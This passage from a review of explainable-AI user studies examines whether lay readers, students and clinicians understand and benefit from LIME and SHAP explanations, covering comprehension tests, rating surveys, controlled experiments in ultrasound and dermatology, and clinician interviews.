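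The public's ratings depended on the format. They rated the SHAP chart and the occlusion chart about the same, although the content differed, and rated the occlusion text about a point higher than the occlusion chart, which had identical content. The medical students also rated the occlusion text above the SHAP chart, but showed no preference between the two occlusion formats. The results for trust were less consistent. The public trusted the occlusion text more than the SHAP chart, while the students trusted the occlusion chart more than the SHAP chart.

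Rago and colleagues left a text version of SHAP out of the design because they could not find a wording that was both faithful to SHAP and easy to follow. That decision is reasonable, but any clinician who wants to describe a SHAP chart to a patient faces the same problem. Preferring text also doesn't guarantee understanding it better. The paper cites earlier work in which lay users preferred visual explanations but often misread them.

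Rago and colleagues then tested what readers had understood. Participants chose which of four sentences best described the percentages they had just seen, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The odds reported in the paper correspond to about 32% correct with SHAP and 24% with occlusion among the public, and about 24% with SHAP and 39% with occlusion among the medical students. Only the students' result with occlusion was reliably better than chance.

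The test was demanding, and Rago and colleagues accept that the task may have been too difficult. The correct answer for SHAP referred to "a representative importance" based on "different configurations of values for other features". One of the wrong answers, "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", is close to what a SHAP value is, so a reader who chose it would still have a usable idea of the chart. For occlusion, the same answer would be badly wrong, as the 108 points show.

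The same participants were much better at identifying the most important input, which had the longest bar. In the public sample, 72% did so for at least three of the four explanations, as did 86% of the students. People can evidently rank the bars on a chart without knowing what the numbers measure.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Someone who understands the ranking may still draw conclusions that the chart does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues measured this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, nearly 80% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk and judged two statements about each as true, false, or impossible to infer. One statement could be checked against the explanation, while the other was about something the explanation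 left out, so its correct answer was always "cannot infer".

One type of explanation was a bar chart of each input's overall importance to the model. It resembles a LIME or SHAP chart but describes the whole model and does not show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. When asked about a statement concerning what the bars show, 68% of participants answered correctly. The other statement said, for example, that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart does not show this, but most participants thought it did. Even with the type of explanation that had the best result on such statements, only 39% recognised that they could not tell. Participants chose "cannot infer" for about two of the eight questions, although it was the right answer to four.

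Among people who saw the importance chart, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised its limits. The two kinds of explanation that people found easiest to understand were also the ones they over-interpreted most.

Xuan and colleagues used transparent models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, to make sure that the explanations were accurate, so the errors came from how readers interpreted them. The result applies only partly to LIME and SHAP, because their bars do have a direction for the case being explained. The corresponding mistakes with these bars would be to assume that they show what would happen if the input changed, or that they apply to other patients.

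*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results from a comparison of several kinds of explanation. Shapley values significantly improved readers' understanding compared with no explanation. But readers wrongly felt that they could tell from the values how to obtain a different outcome, and they overestimated how well they could apply what they had learned to other cases.

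### Felt and tested understanding

The *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's tendency to believe that they understand something in more detail than they do. The belief often weakens when they are asked to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in 40 people in a supervised study and 107 crowd workers online. The participants had no technical background and used a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP explanations for individual cases to work out how a model behaved in general. Their sense of understanding fell once the researchers examined it.

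Technical training does not remove the gap. Jalali and colleagues asked 20 of their participants which of the two homes in the comprehension task was harder. Fifteen said the first, and some explained that they knew how to use the charts by the second. None of the fifteen answered the questions about the second home correctly.

The link between confidence and comprehension may depend on the method. In that study, more confident SHAP readers scored higher. LIME readers with high confidence had a median comprehension score of 10, compared with 14 for those with average confidence. Highly experienced LIME readers often answered quickly and did worse than less experienced readers who took their time. Each group had fewer than a dozen people, so these patterns are only suggestive, but they are a reason not to assume that a data scientist will read a LIME chart well.

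Wang and Yin found a similar result in a much larger experiment, which tested four kinds of explanation on 782 people using a model that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. According to the summary in *A Study Comparing Explainability Methods* (Matejová, Gojdičová and Paralič, 2025), all four made people feel that they understood the model better, but only overall importance rankings and examples of how a different input would change the result raised their scores on objective questions. Feature contributions, the kind of explanation that LIME and SHAP provide, did not raise scores.

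### Ratings in recent studies

Many studies measure only what readers say about the explanations, and these ratings often favour LIME over SHAP. The 25 computer science students whom Matejová and colleagues surveyed gave LIME 4.2 out of 5 for understandability and SHAP 3.76, but rated SHAP slightly higher on trust. With so few students and such varied answers, chance could explain either difference. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (2021), 55% of readers shown LIME explanations found them good enough to trust the predictions, compared with 31.6% of those shown SHAP explanations. The group given no explanations rated the experience highest, probably because it had less to read.

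Different audiences have had trouble with SHAP's complexity. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an experiment with credit data in which non-experts found SHAP hard to understand, mainly because of how it handled probabilities. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which SHAP's charts took more mental effort than simpler explanations and users were less likely to understand them. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts considered which explanations would satisfy European data protection law. Some found SHAP plots confusing and two thought they might mislead, though one said they made the model understandable.

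Lay readers do not necessarily like LIME, even though it scores above SHAP in some ratings. In *Mind the XAI Gap* (2025), non-experts rated LIME charts at −0.30 on a scale from confusing to clear, where zero is neutral, and explanations written by a language model at 1.05. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports that users strongly preferred a SHAP chart with accompanying text to simpler outputs. The public also preferred text in the cancer study. The same caution applies here, because fluent prose can make readers feel that they understand a model without improving their answers about it. In a hospital, someone would also have to check that the text described the chart correctly.

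Tests of comprehension remain less common. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) had ten novices and ten experts use a no-code program to generate and interpret several kinds of explanation, including KernelSHAP. Its stated aims were to assess the interface's usability and users' satisfaction. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, urges researchers to run user studies more consistently and scientifically.

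Such studies could also test how readers interpret LIME's run-to-run instability. Ribeiro, Jalali, Knapič and their colleagues gave readers one LIME explanation per case, so they did not test what people conclude when a second run produces different bars. In Jalali's study, a rerun could have changed only the lengths and order of the bars, because the model had just five inputs. For the sepsis model with 600 inputs, a rerun could replace two or three of the five inputs listed. Researchers could show readers charts from two runs on the same case and ask whether the patient had changed, the model had changed, or neither.

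## Experiments and rating studies with clinicians

Most studies of clinicians record whether they approve of an explanation. Fewer examine whether the clinicians understand it, and even fewer examine whether it improves their decisions.

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of explanations in clinical decision tools, all from leading journals and conferences. SHAP appears in 12 of them and LIME in five. Twenty of the 31 studies used questionnaires, and the other 11 used interviews, focus groups or sessions in which clinicians thought aloud while using a tool. The typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians.

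The review classes clinicians' opinions as positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. These counts may overstate clinicians' approval, because many of the researchers had built the tool they were testing, and clinicians who volunteer to try a new tool may already be inclined to like it. Clinicians also tend to favour explanations in principle. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, nurses and physicians rated explanations as important before seeing any of the study's cases, and their ratings barely changed afterwards.

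### SHAP against two other explanations

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues recruited ten doctors at a hospital in Pavia, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases. The doctors reviewed records of patients who had arrived with COVID-19, along with a model's prediction of whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. They had watched a training video on how to read the explanations.

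Each doctor judged ten patients and saw three explanations for each. One was a SHAP chart. Another came from AraucanaXAI, which fits a small decision tree around the case and can turn it into if-then rules. The third was a Bayesian network, a separate model that doctors can inspect directly.

SHAP was the favourite in 58 of the 100 reviews. It was also rated the easiest to understand and the most helpful for the decision, which Bergomi and colleagues attribute to its simple display. Two of the doctors thought aloud as they worked, and both spent about 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 on a tree. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, compared with 44% for emergency doctors, who chose the tree 36% of the time.

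Individual doctors' preferences varied even more. Two doctors, one from each specialty, rated the explanations for each patient, and none of the five pairs reached even moderate agreement on any of the three methods.

More worryingly, the doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Each doctor saw five correct predictions and five wrong ones, and knew that some would be wrong. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Both doctors who thought aloud agreed with nine out of ten predictions.

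Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. That is plausible, but the study can't show that the explanations caused the bias. No doctor saw a prediction without explanations, and none recorded a decision before seeing the prediction, so some might have made the same mistakes unaided. The five correct predictions always came first, so the doctors may have come to trust the model before they saw a wrong one. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the interviews suggested that many of these patients were borderline. The study also can't compare the methods' effects on reliance, because doctors said whether they agreed only after seeing all three explanations.

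Doctors with more years of practice tended to agree with the model's predictions more often. The two who had described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed with 90% of the predictions, while the three who knew something about AI agreed with 70% to 80%. With ten participants, these patterns are only tentative, but they do not support the idea that senior or sceptical doctors will catch a model's errors.

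### What a panel of five or twelve can show

Papers that introduce a new clinical model often include a short survey of clinicians. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi asked five clinicians to rate seven statements about SHAP explanations. The mean ratings ranged from 3.60 to 4.60.

The waterfall chart had a mean rating of 3.80, with a standard deviation of 0.84. The only five whole-number ratings that give those figures are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. If the clinician who gave the 5 had given a 2, the mean would have been 3.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.8 to 4.8, which is twice as wide as the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated statements. Algeffari and colleagues treat the survey only as a source of hypotheses.

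Clinicians gave their highest rating, 4.60, to how well SHAP's ranking of inputs matched clinical experience. But one of the high-ranking inputs was the patient's current HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and the study defined remission partly as an HbA1c below 6.5%. Any competent model would use that input, so the rating is weak evidence that the clinicians learned anything useful from SHAP.

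Asking more clinicians the same kind of question doesn't solve the problem. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), Khalid, Hussain and colleagues used a language model to turn SHAP values for single heartbeats into short written reports, which they showed to 12 cardiologists. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. With 12 people, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion whose trust increased runs from 61.5% to 99.8%.

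Even if many more cardiologists had given the same answer, the survey could not show whether the explanations help them, because it had no comparison group that saw the prediction alone and did not measure whether the cardiologists diagnosed heartbeats more accurately. The paper's two sample reports both explain correct predictions, so they do not show how cardiologists would react to an equally fluent report on an incorrect one.

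### Ratings of LIME

Kumar and colleagues ran a more demanding test of LIME in 2020, using a random forest that predicts sepsis, according to the review by Gambetti and colleagues. Physicians ranked the most important inputs themselves before they saw LIME's list. They agreed with the model's prediction in 87% of cases, and LIME's list shared at least two inputs with theirs in 69%. Although 78% of the physicians were satisfied, inconsistencies in LIME's explanations limited their trust.

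Asking the physicians for their own ranking first was a good idea, because they could not simply approve whatever LIME showed them. But the overlap between their ranking and LIME's measures how plausible the explanation is, not how faithfully it describes the model. If the model is bad, a faithful explanation should disagree with the physicians' ranking.

*Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe and colleagues, 2024) compared LIME with Grad-CAM, which uses a neural network's internal signals to colour the image regions that influenced its output. The study surveyed 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, about explanations of pneumonia on chest X-rays and COVID-19 on CT scans. Only four had heard of such methods. Twenty rated Grad-CAM's usefulness positively, but the paper counts 3 out of 5, the middle of the scale, as positive.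 Gambetti and colleagues report that the clinicians preferred Grad-CAM to LIME overall.

The methods may not fully explain that preference, because the paper says the CT explanations came from different networks, MobileNetV2 for Grad-CAM and ResNet-101 for LIME. The clinicians also did not make diagnoses that the researchers could score. Ihongbe and colleagues left SHAP out because its explanations were less stable and less accurate in their early trials on these images. SHAP was usually more stable than LIME on tables of numbers, so a hospital can't assume that results for one type of data apply to the other.

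### Do clinicians understand the charts?

The doctors in Bergomi's study rated whether each explanation was easy to understand, but nobody tested whether they had understood it. The closest thing to such a test for SHAP is the cancer-risk experiment by Rago and colleagues, in which medical students did no better than guessing when asked what SHAP's percentages meant.

The remaining evidence comes from what clinicians say. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* surveyed users of a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS. It concludes that clinicians may understand SHAP values, but not well enough without a spoken explanation. Two of the five clinicians in the diabetes survey said SHAP's summary plot needed more explanation. An endocrinologist on the panel warned that colleagues untrained in data science might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the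 size of a clinical effect.

The diabetes paper shows how easily medical knowledge can lead to a wrong reading. In its sample waterfall chart, an HbA1c of 5.5% lowers the predicted chance of remission. The text attributes this to "persisting hyperglycemia", or high blood sugar, but 5.5% is well below the paper's own limit of 6.5% for remission. Since the medical explanation does not fit the patient, the strange bar should have raised questions about the model.

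Adding an explanation may not make clinicians feel that they understand a model better. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki et al., 2023) compared health professionals' responses to a model's output with and without an explanation. The explanation did not significantly improve their satisfaction, trust or sense of how the model had reached its recommendation. Most had already responded well to the output alone.

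Finding an explanation clear may even be associated with worse performance. Gambetti and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gombolay and colleagues that gave clinicians several kinds of explanation for decisions in neurology. The clinicians rated decision trees the most explainable, but higher explainability ratings were associated with worse performance, as was more experience in neurology. Satisfaction surveys could therefore lead a hospital to choose the wrong explanations.

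### Estimating the age of a fetus

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to compare three conditions: clinicians alone, clinicians with a prediction, and clinicians with a prediction and an explanation. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Each participant judged 65 images under each condition, always in that order.

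The model compares parts of a scan with parts of scans from its training data. Its explanations show the matching images with heatmaps and do not use LIME or SHAP. A sonographer reasons similarly when saying that a fetus looks like others seen at 30 weeks.

| Average per participant | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
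| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The predictions cut the error by a third. The explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, but not significantly (p = 0.6). The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 4 days worse to 7 days better, so the study can't rule out either a useful benefit or harm. Practice could also explain a small improvement, because the explanations always came last.

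The effect of explanations varied widely between participants, which the averages don't show. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without them. Participants who said the explanations had helped tended to improve, but age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used them to choose which staff should see explanations.

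Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether participants relied on the model at the right times. *Over-reliance* meant following the model when its estimate was worse than the participant's own. For example, if the true age is 200 days and a sonographer first estimates 190, moving towards the model's estimate of 215 is over-reliance, because the model's error is 15 days and the sonographer's is 10. *Under-reliance* meant ignoring the model when its estimate was closer to the truth. Participants made the appropriate choice in 65.8% of cases with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, but the change was not significant.

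Confidence rose slightly but significantly with the explanations, while trust in the model did not. Participants were less comfortable with using such a tool in their own practice after the study than before it. The task may have influenced all these results, because sonographers normally measure a fetus and aren't trained to judge its age by eye. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

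The earlier experiments that Nicolson and colleagues review are no more encouraging. Gaube and colleagues found that explanations helped people who did not specialize in reading X-rays but did not significantly help specialists. In an experiment on choosing antidepressants, explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' choices worse. In a study of prescribing, Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between how useful doctors said an explanation was and how much it influenced them, which directly challenges studies that rely on ratings.

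### Diagnosing skin disease

A much larger experiment appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports on 153 primary care physicians who were asked to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Each physician judged 12 cases and was placed in one of four groups. One group received only the model's prediction and its confidence. The other three also received either a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. No group received LIME or SHAP explanations.

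Without help, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. Their average accuracy was highest in that condition, but the difference from the written explanation was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of the written explanation. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that explanations made physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did, and only weak evidence that they made them less accurate.

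One benefit of the written explanations, however, was that physicians who received them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. Without AI, confidence had almost no relation to accuracy. This benefit could matter as much as a small gain in accuracy, because a doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can ask for a second opinion.

Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. In a separate test with an easier task, wrong predictions clearly misled members of the public. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much, and some of their apparent resistance may reflect the difficulty of the task. Better evidence that expertise protected them is that 320 medical students followed the AI more than the physicians did on the same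 cases.

The measure of deference has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they never gave a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong. Suppose a physician ignores the AI, has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly and sees two cases where the AI is wrong. That physician has a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both and being counted as deferential. The definition therefore partly produces the finding that deferential physicians started with lower accuracy.

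The timing of the AI's answer may also affect how much physicians defer to it. Half of the experiment's conditions showed the answer before the physician made a diagnosis. Among physicians given written explanations, this order raised the share who counted as deferential by 19 percentage points, the largest rise for any format. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, which would also let a hospital see how often the AI changes their minds.

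Studies of specialists have produced more favourable results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave a text explanation and marked the relevant regions than when it gave only a classification. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), reports a gain in accuracy too. These explanations were designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. A specialist can check them against the image, but a clinician cannot check a SHAP value of +0.3 for lactate against anything observed at the bedside.

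### Scored decisions with LIME or SHAP

No published trial appears to have compared LIME with SHAP among clinicians on a task with correct answers. A review by Gambetti and colleagues includes 12 SHAP studies, for which they report opinions, agreement with the model and willingness to accept its advice, but no change in the accuracy of clinicians' decisions. They also describe a 2021 LIME study by Matthiesen and colleagues, in which explanations of the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm made clinicians more confident but didn't change their decisions.

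In the largest controlled comparison involving SHAP in the review, Hur and colleagues (2025) showed 63 clinicians a model's estimate of how much blood a patient would need for chest surgery. The estimate came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. The version with the clinical explanation scored significantly higher than the other two on trust, satisfaction and acceptance. This suggests that a SHAP chart alone is not the best format for clinicians, but acceptance does not measure whether they ordered the right amount of blood.

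A 2019 study by Brennan and colleagues comes closer to testing accuracy. Physicians estimated the risk of complications after surgery with help from a tool that listed the three inputs contributing most to each prediction. Their classification of patients improved by 12% for kidney injury and 16% for admission to intensive care. The tool did not use LIME or SHAP, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the three listed inputs from that of the prediction itself.

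A precise comparison of LIME with SHAP would need far more clinicians than these studies usually recruit. The skin experiment had about 38 physicians per format, which gave a margin of error of about plus or minus 12.5 percentage points for the difference between two formats. Halving that margin would take four times as many clinicians, or about 150 per method.

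## Interviews, field use and the question of training

A clinician who rates a SHAP chart four out of five may still have misread its axis. Interviews can reveal such mistakes because participants have to say what they think the chart means. Interviews can also show what clinicians look for in an explanation and don't find.

### Heart specialists and three explanations

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist in Germany about a planned warning system for decompensation. In decompensation, a weak heart stops coping and fluid builds up in the body. A random forest estimated the risk from seven blood measurements, and every participant saw the same patient's prediction explained in three ways. SHAP produced a bar chart, *counterfactuals* produced a table of changed measurements that would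 alter the model's estimate, and *anchors* produced a two-measurement rule that put the risk between 67% and 100%.

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked Anchors last. Participants liked SHAP's bars and colours, which let them quickly see the measurements that mattered. Ten complained that the Anchors rule was too simple or added little to what they already knew.

Yet seven participants were unsure about some part of the SHAP chart, such as what its axis measured, and one cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Six misread the counterfactuals, mistaking three alternative scenarios for measurements taken over time. Haas and colleagues report that a brief explanation resolved the confusion about SHAP. But they did not test understanding with questions that had correct answers, so participants may have stopped asking about the chart without understanding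 it.

The answers suggest that some participants still misunderstood the SHAP chart. Nine thought it gave information about the prediction's reliability. It does not, because the bars add up to the prediction whether it is right or wrong. Four thought the chart could help them choose a treatment, and one cardiologist would have considered it when setting drug doses. These uses treat a bar as the effect of changing a measurement, the error Dillon and colleagues demonstrated with simulated customers.

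Participants were more critical of the counterfactuals. One warned that a scenario with higher haemoglobin might prompt somebody to give an inappropriate transfusion, and called the sodium level in another scenario incompatible with life. SHAP's usual way of filling in absent inputs can also create impossible patients, but clinicians don't see them and so can't object to them.

Participants clearly preferred SHAP, but they were reacting to a single patient's chart. Haas and colleagues recruited them through professional networks, which may have favoured people interested in digital medicine, although eight had never used AI at work.

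### When two explanations disagree

LIME and SHAP can rank the same inputs differently, which might undermine clinicians' trust. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about this problem. Their tool predicts up to eight hours ahead that a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score.

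Participants looked at predictions for two patients. For each patient, the screen listed the three main factors behind the prediction according to each of two explanation methods, which the paper does not name. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm first, while the other did not list it. For the second patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

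The disagreement did not trouble the participants much. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and be only one consideration among many. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would have taken an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong.

This attitude is sensible for an alert, because somebody goes to the bedside whichever factor is listed first. It would be riskier if the listed factors determined the treatment. If one method lists breathing first and the other lists blood pressure, a doctor who acts on the list might order different tests depending on which method was used.

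Every prediction in the study was also correct, so tolerating a bad explanation did no harm. False alarms would be a harder test, because an implausible explanation might help a doctor dismiss the alert, while a plausible one might persuade the doctor to act on it. With only correct alerts, Rahman and colleagues could not test whether clinicians would notice the difference.

They also judged the explanations by whether they named the vital sign that set off the alarm. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the model had already made its prediction and may have relied on something else. Participants used a similar standard, but someone who picks the explanation they agree with is no longer using it to check the model. Twelve said that agreement with their own thinking increased their trust, and one doctor preferred the method that fitted what they already believed about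 the patient.

Three participants objected that factors without an obvious meaning could confuse them. One said such information was enough to make them less certain, which would be desirable if the prediction were bad.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and matter less once clinicians have seen it perform well. This is plausible, but it is a prediction by participants who had not yet been through that process. Eleven had used decision-support tools without AI, and the other three had used no computer-based tools of this kind.

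### Inputs that clinicians could not judge

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy about a tool being developed to detect early *cachexia*, a dangerous loss of muscle and often of fat, in people with lung cancer. The tool analyses PET/CT scans, which combine images of the body's structure and metabolism. The clinicians saw a mock SHAP screen for an invented patient, with inputs such as torso fat and measurements of the pancreas and the iliopsoas, a hip muscle. The interviewer explained what the screen showed.

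Seven of the 13 clinicians said they were familiar with the inputs, and five said they knew some of them. But ten said they could not use the explanation to judge whether the prediction was valid. The two who said they could were specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans. When questioned further, some who had claimed familiarity knew little more than the inputs' names. One could link only one input, the fat under the skin, to cachexia.

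Most of these clinicians had no idea what a worrying pancreas measurement would look like, so a lesson on Shapley values would not have solved this problem. Medical expertise did not carry over from one specialty to another, even among people who dealt with the same disease. The doctor in the LIME paper's flu example, by contrast, could compare sneezing and headache with medical knowledge.

The problem was less serious for nuclear medicine specialists, who rarely meet the patients whose scans they read, than for the oncologists and palliative care doctors, who would have to explain to patients why treatment for cachexia should start and could not interpret the reasons on the screen. Before seeing the screen, seven of the 13 clinicians had called an explanation essential.

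All of this rests on what the clinicians said about themselves. Nobody checked whether the two nuclear medicine specialists could have caught a wrong prediction. The ten who said they couldn't are more convincing, because people in an interview usually want to appear competent.

### A year of nurse scheduling

Evidence from everyday use is much rarer than evidence from interviews. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) followed 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan through six months of manual scheduling and six months with an AI system. The readers were nurses, but the predictions were for staff planning and not about patients.

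The system used a random forest to predict how much work each nurse could take on, based on 18 inputs that included fatigue and recent overtime. SHAP explained that prediction, and a separate program then assigned the shifts. Before the system went live, every nurse had one hour of training on how to use it and how to interpret SHAP.

Afterwards, 82 of the 156 nurses viewed their SHAP explanations at least once per scheduling cycle. In a survey, 122 said the explanations had helped them understand their shifts, 40 more than the number who viewed them that often. Nurses who looked more often were also more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.456, or about a fifth of the variation in satisfaction. Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may have been more inclined to look.

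The study did not test whether the nurses read the charts correctly, and the paper lists this as a limitation. About half the staff were regular users after an hour of training, but nobody knows how many of them understood the charts. The study also had no untrained group for comparison.

Managers valued the explanations as a way to settle arguments. One reported fewer complaints because nurses who questioned an assignment could now see the SHAP explanation for it. But the SHAP values explained only the model of each nurse's capacity, and the shifts also depended on minimum staffing, legal rest periods and other nurses' preferences. If a nurse has to work on Saturday night because the only two colleagues with the right qualifications are on leave, the chart might show a low fatigue score, which is accurate but not the main reason for the assignment. The nurse could then drop the complaint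 without learning that reason.

The schedules themselves also became fairer. Before the change, nurses with less than three years' experience made up 27% of the staff but worked 42% of the night shifts. Afterwards they worked 27%. Average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, and fairer shifts could explain much of that rise. Measuring what SHAP added would require a comparison with nurses who got the same schedules without explanations.

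### Is a short introduction enough?

Researchers disagree about how to deal with such misunderstandings. Some think SHAP charts are intuitive, or become so after a few minutes. Haas and colleagues argue that the bars resemble displays clinicians already know. Because few of their participants asked in detail what SHAP values mean, they infer that clinicians need practical guidance more than technical knowledge. Long lessons might burden busy staff further. The team recommends plain-language legends, short tutorials and a growing collection of example cases.

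Other studies of preferences fit this view. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025) reviewed 22 studies and found that health professionals mainly wanted explanations of individual cases, including which inputs mattered. They often mentioned visual displays as a reason to trust a tool. Doctors in the study by Bergomi and colleagues also favoured SHAP.

In the study by Rago and colleagues, medical students could usually name the most important input, which is the best evidence that people can read something from these charts without much teaching. That may be enough for a doctor who only wants to know which measurement to look at first.

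Most of the clinicians who found SHAP clear had received some instruction first, which weakens this argument. The table compares how researchers prepared the participants in each study and whether they then tested comprehension.

| Study | Participants | Preparation | Test of what the explanation means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10 doctors | Recorded video on the prediction task and how to read each explanation | No |
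| Haas and colleagues | 15 heart specialists and others | Brief introduction to each explanation, with help during the interview | No |
| Cachexia interviews | 13 clinicians | Interviewer explained the screen | No |
| Shia and colleagues | 156 nurses | One hour of training | No |
| Rago and colleagues | 69 medical students, 94 members of the public | Illustrated example, then a written legend with every explanation | Yes |
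| Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* | 10 cardiologists and internists | None reported | No |

Haas and colleagues describe their results as perceptions after guided orientation. They also mention an earlier set of 11 interviews in which clinicians received an information sheet beforehand and again favoured SHAP. These studies may predict fairly well what happens in a hospital that introduces the tool properly, but they are much less informative about a locum doctor who first sees the chart on a night shift.

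Rago's experiment is the only one in the table that tested what participants thought the numbers meant. Every SHAP chart had a legend describing each percentage as "an indicative importance only aggregated over various combinations of values for other features". The correct answer in the test was nearly a paraphrase of this description, yet the medical students chose it no more often than chance.

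The legend was arguably hard to understand, and participants, unlike the cardiologists, could not ask anyone what it meant. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life* found that clinicians needed spoken help. Rago's result is therefore stronger evidence against a dense written legend than against a five-minute explanation from a colleague who knows the method.

There is also some evidence that a familiar-looking chart is not enough to change what doctors do. Rago and colleagues describe an experiment by Pálfi and colleagues in which general practitioners saw a cancer risk estimate and a chart of how much each factor contributed. The chart did not increase their trust in the algorithm or their use of its advice. Pálfi and colleagues suspected that the doctors had trouble understanding it. The chart used the model's regression weights, not SHAP values, but it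 would look much like a SHAP chart to a doctor.

Hossain and colleagues showed ten clinicians several explanations of heart disease predictions for three patients. The clinicians rated LIME's explanations 3.1 out of 5 for usefulness on average and criticized them as "too abstract for clinical decisions without additional training". They rated a SHAP chart 4.5, but it was a global chart, which ranks the inputs for all patients. They also saw SHAP waterfall charts for individual patients, but the paper reports no rating for those. The ratings therefore do not show that a LIME chart needs more training than a SHAP chart for the same patient.

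LIME would probably still need a longer lesson. Besides learning that the bars describe the model, a reader would have to learn where the ranges beside the bars come from, why the bars don't add up to the prediction, and why a second run might change them. Jalali and colleagues' participants found the ranges particularly confusing.

### Changing the chart

Designers could replace the standard chart instead of teaching clinicians to read it. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CHiRPE* for a system that estimates psychosis risk from clinical interview transcripts. Standard SHAP output for text gives each word a bar or a colour. Fong and colleagues worked with clinicians on alternatives that group the SHAP values by symptom or turn them into text. They then asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants to rate how interpretable each format was.

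| Format | Average rating (of 5) |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of individual words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words coloured by SHAP value | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One written narrative | 4.08 |
| Most influential sentence for each symptom | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |

The combination of chart and text was rated highest, but replacing words with symptoms in the bar chart had already raised the rating by 1.53 points, about 70% of the gap between the worst format and the best. Psychiatrists assess symptoms such as ideas of guilt every day, but a bar for the word "always" means little to them.

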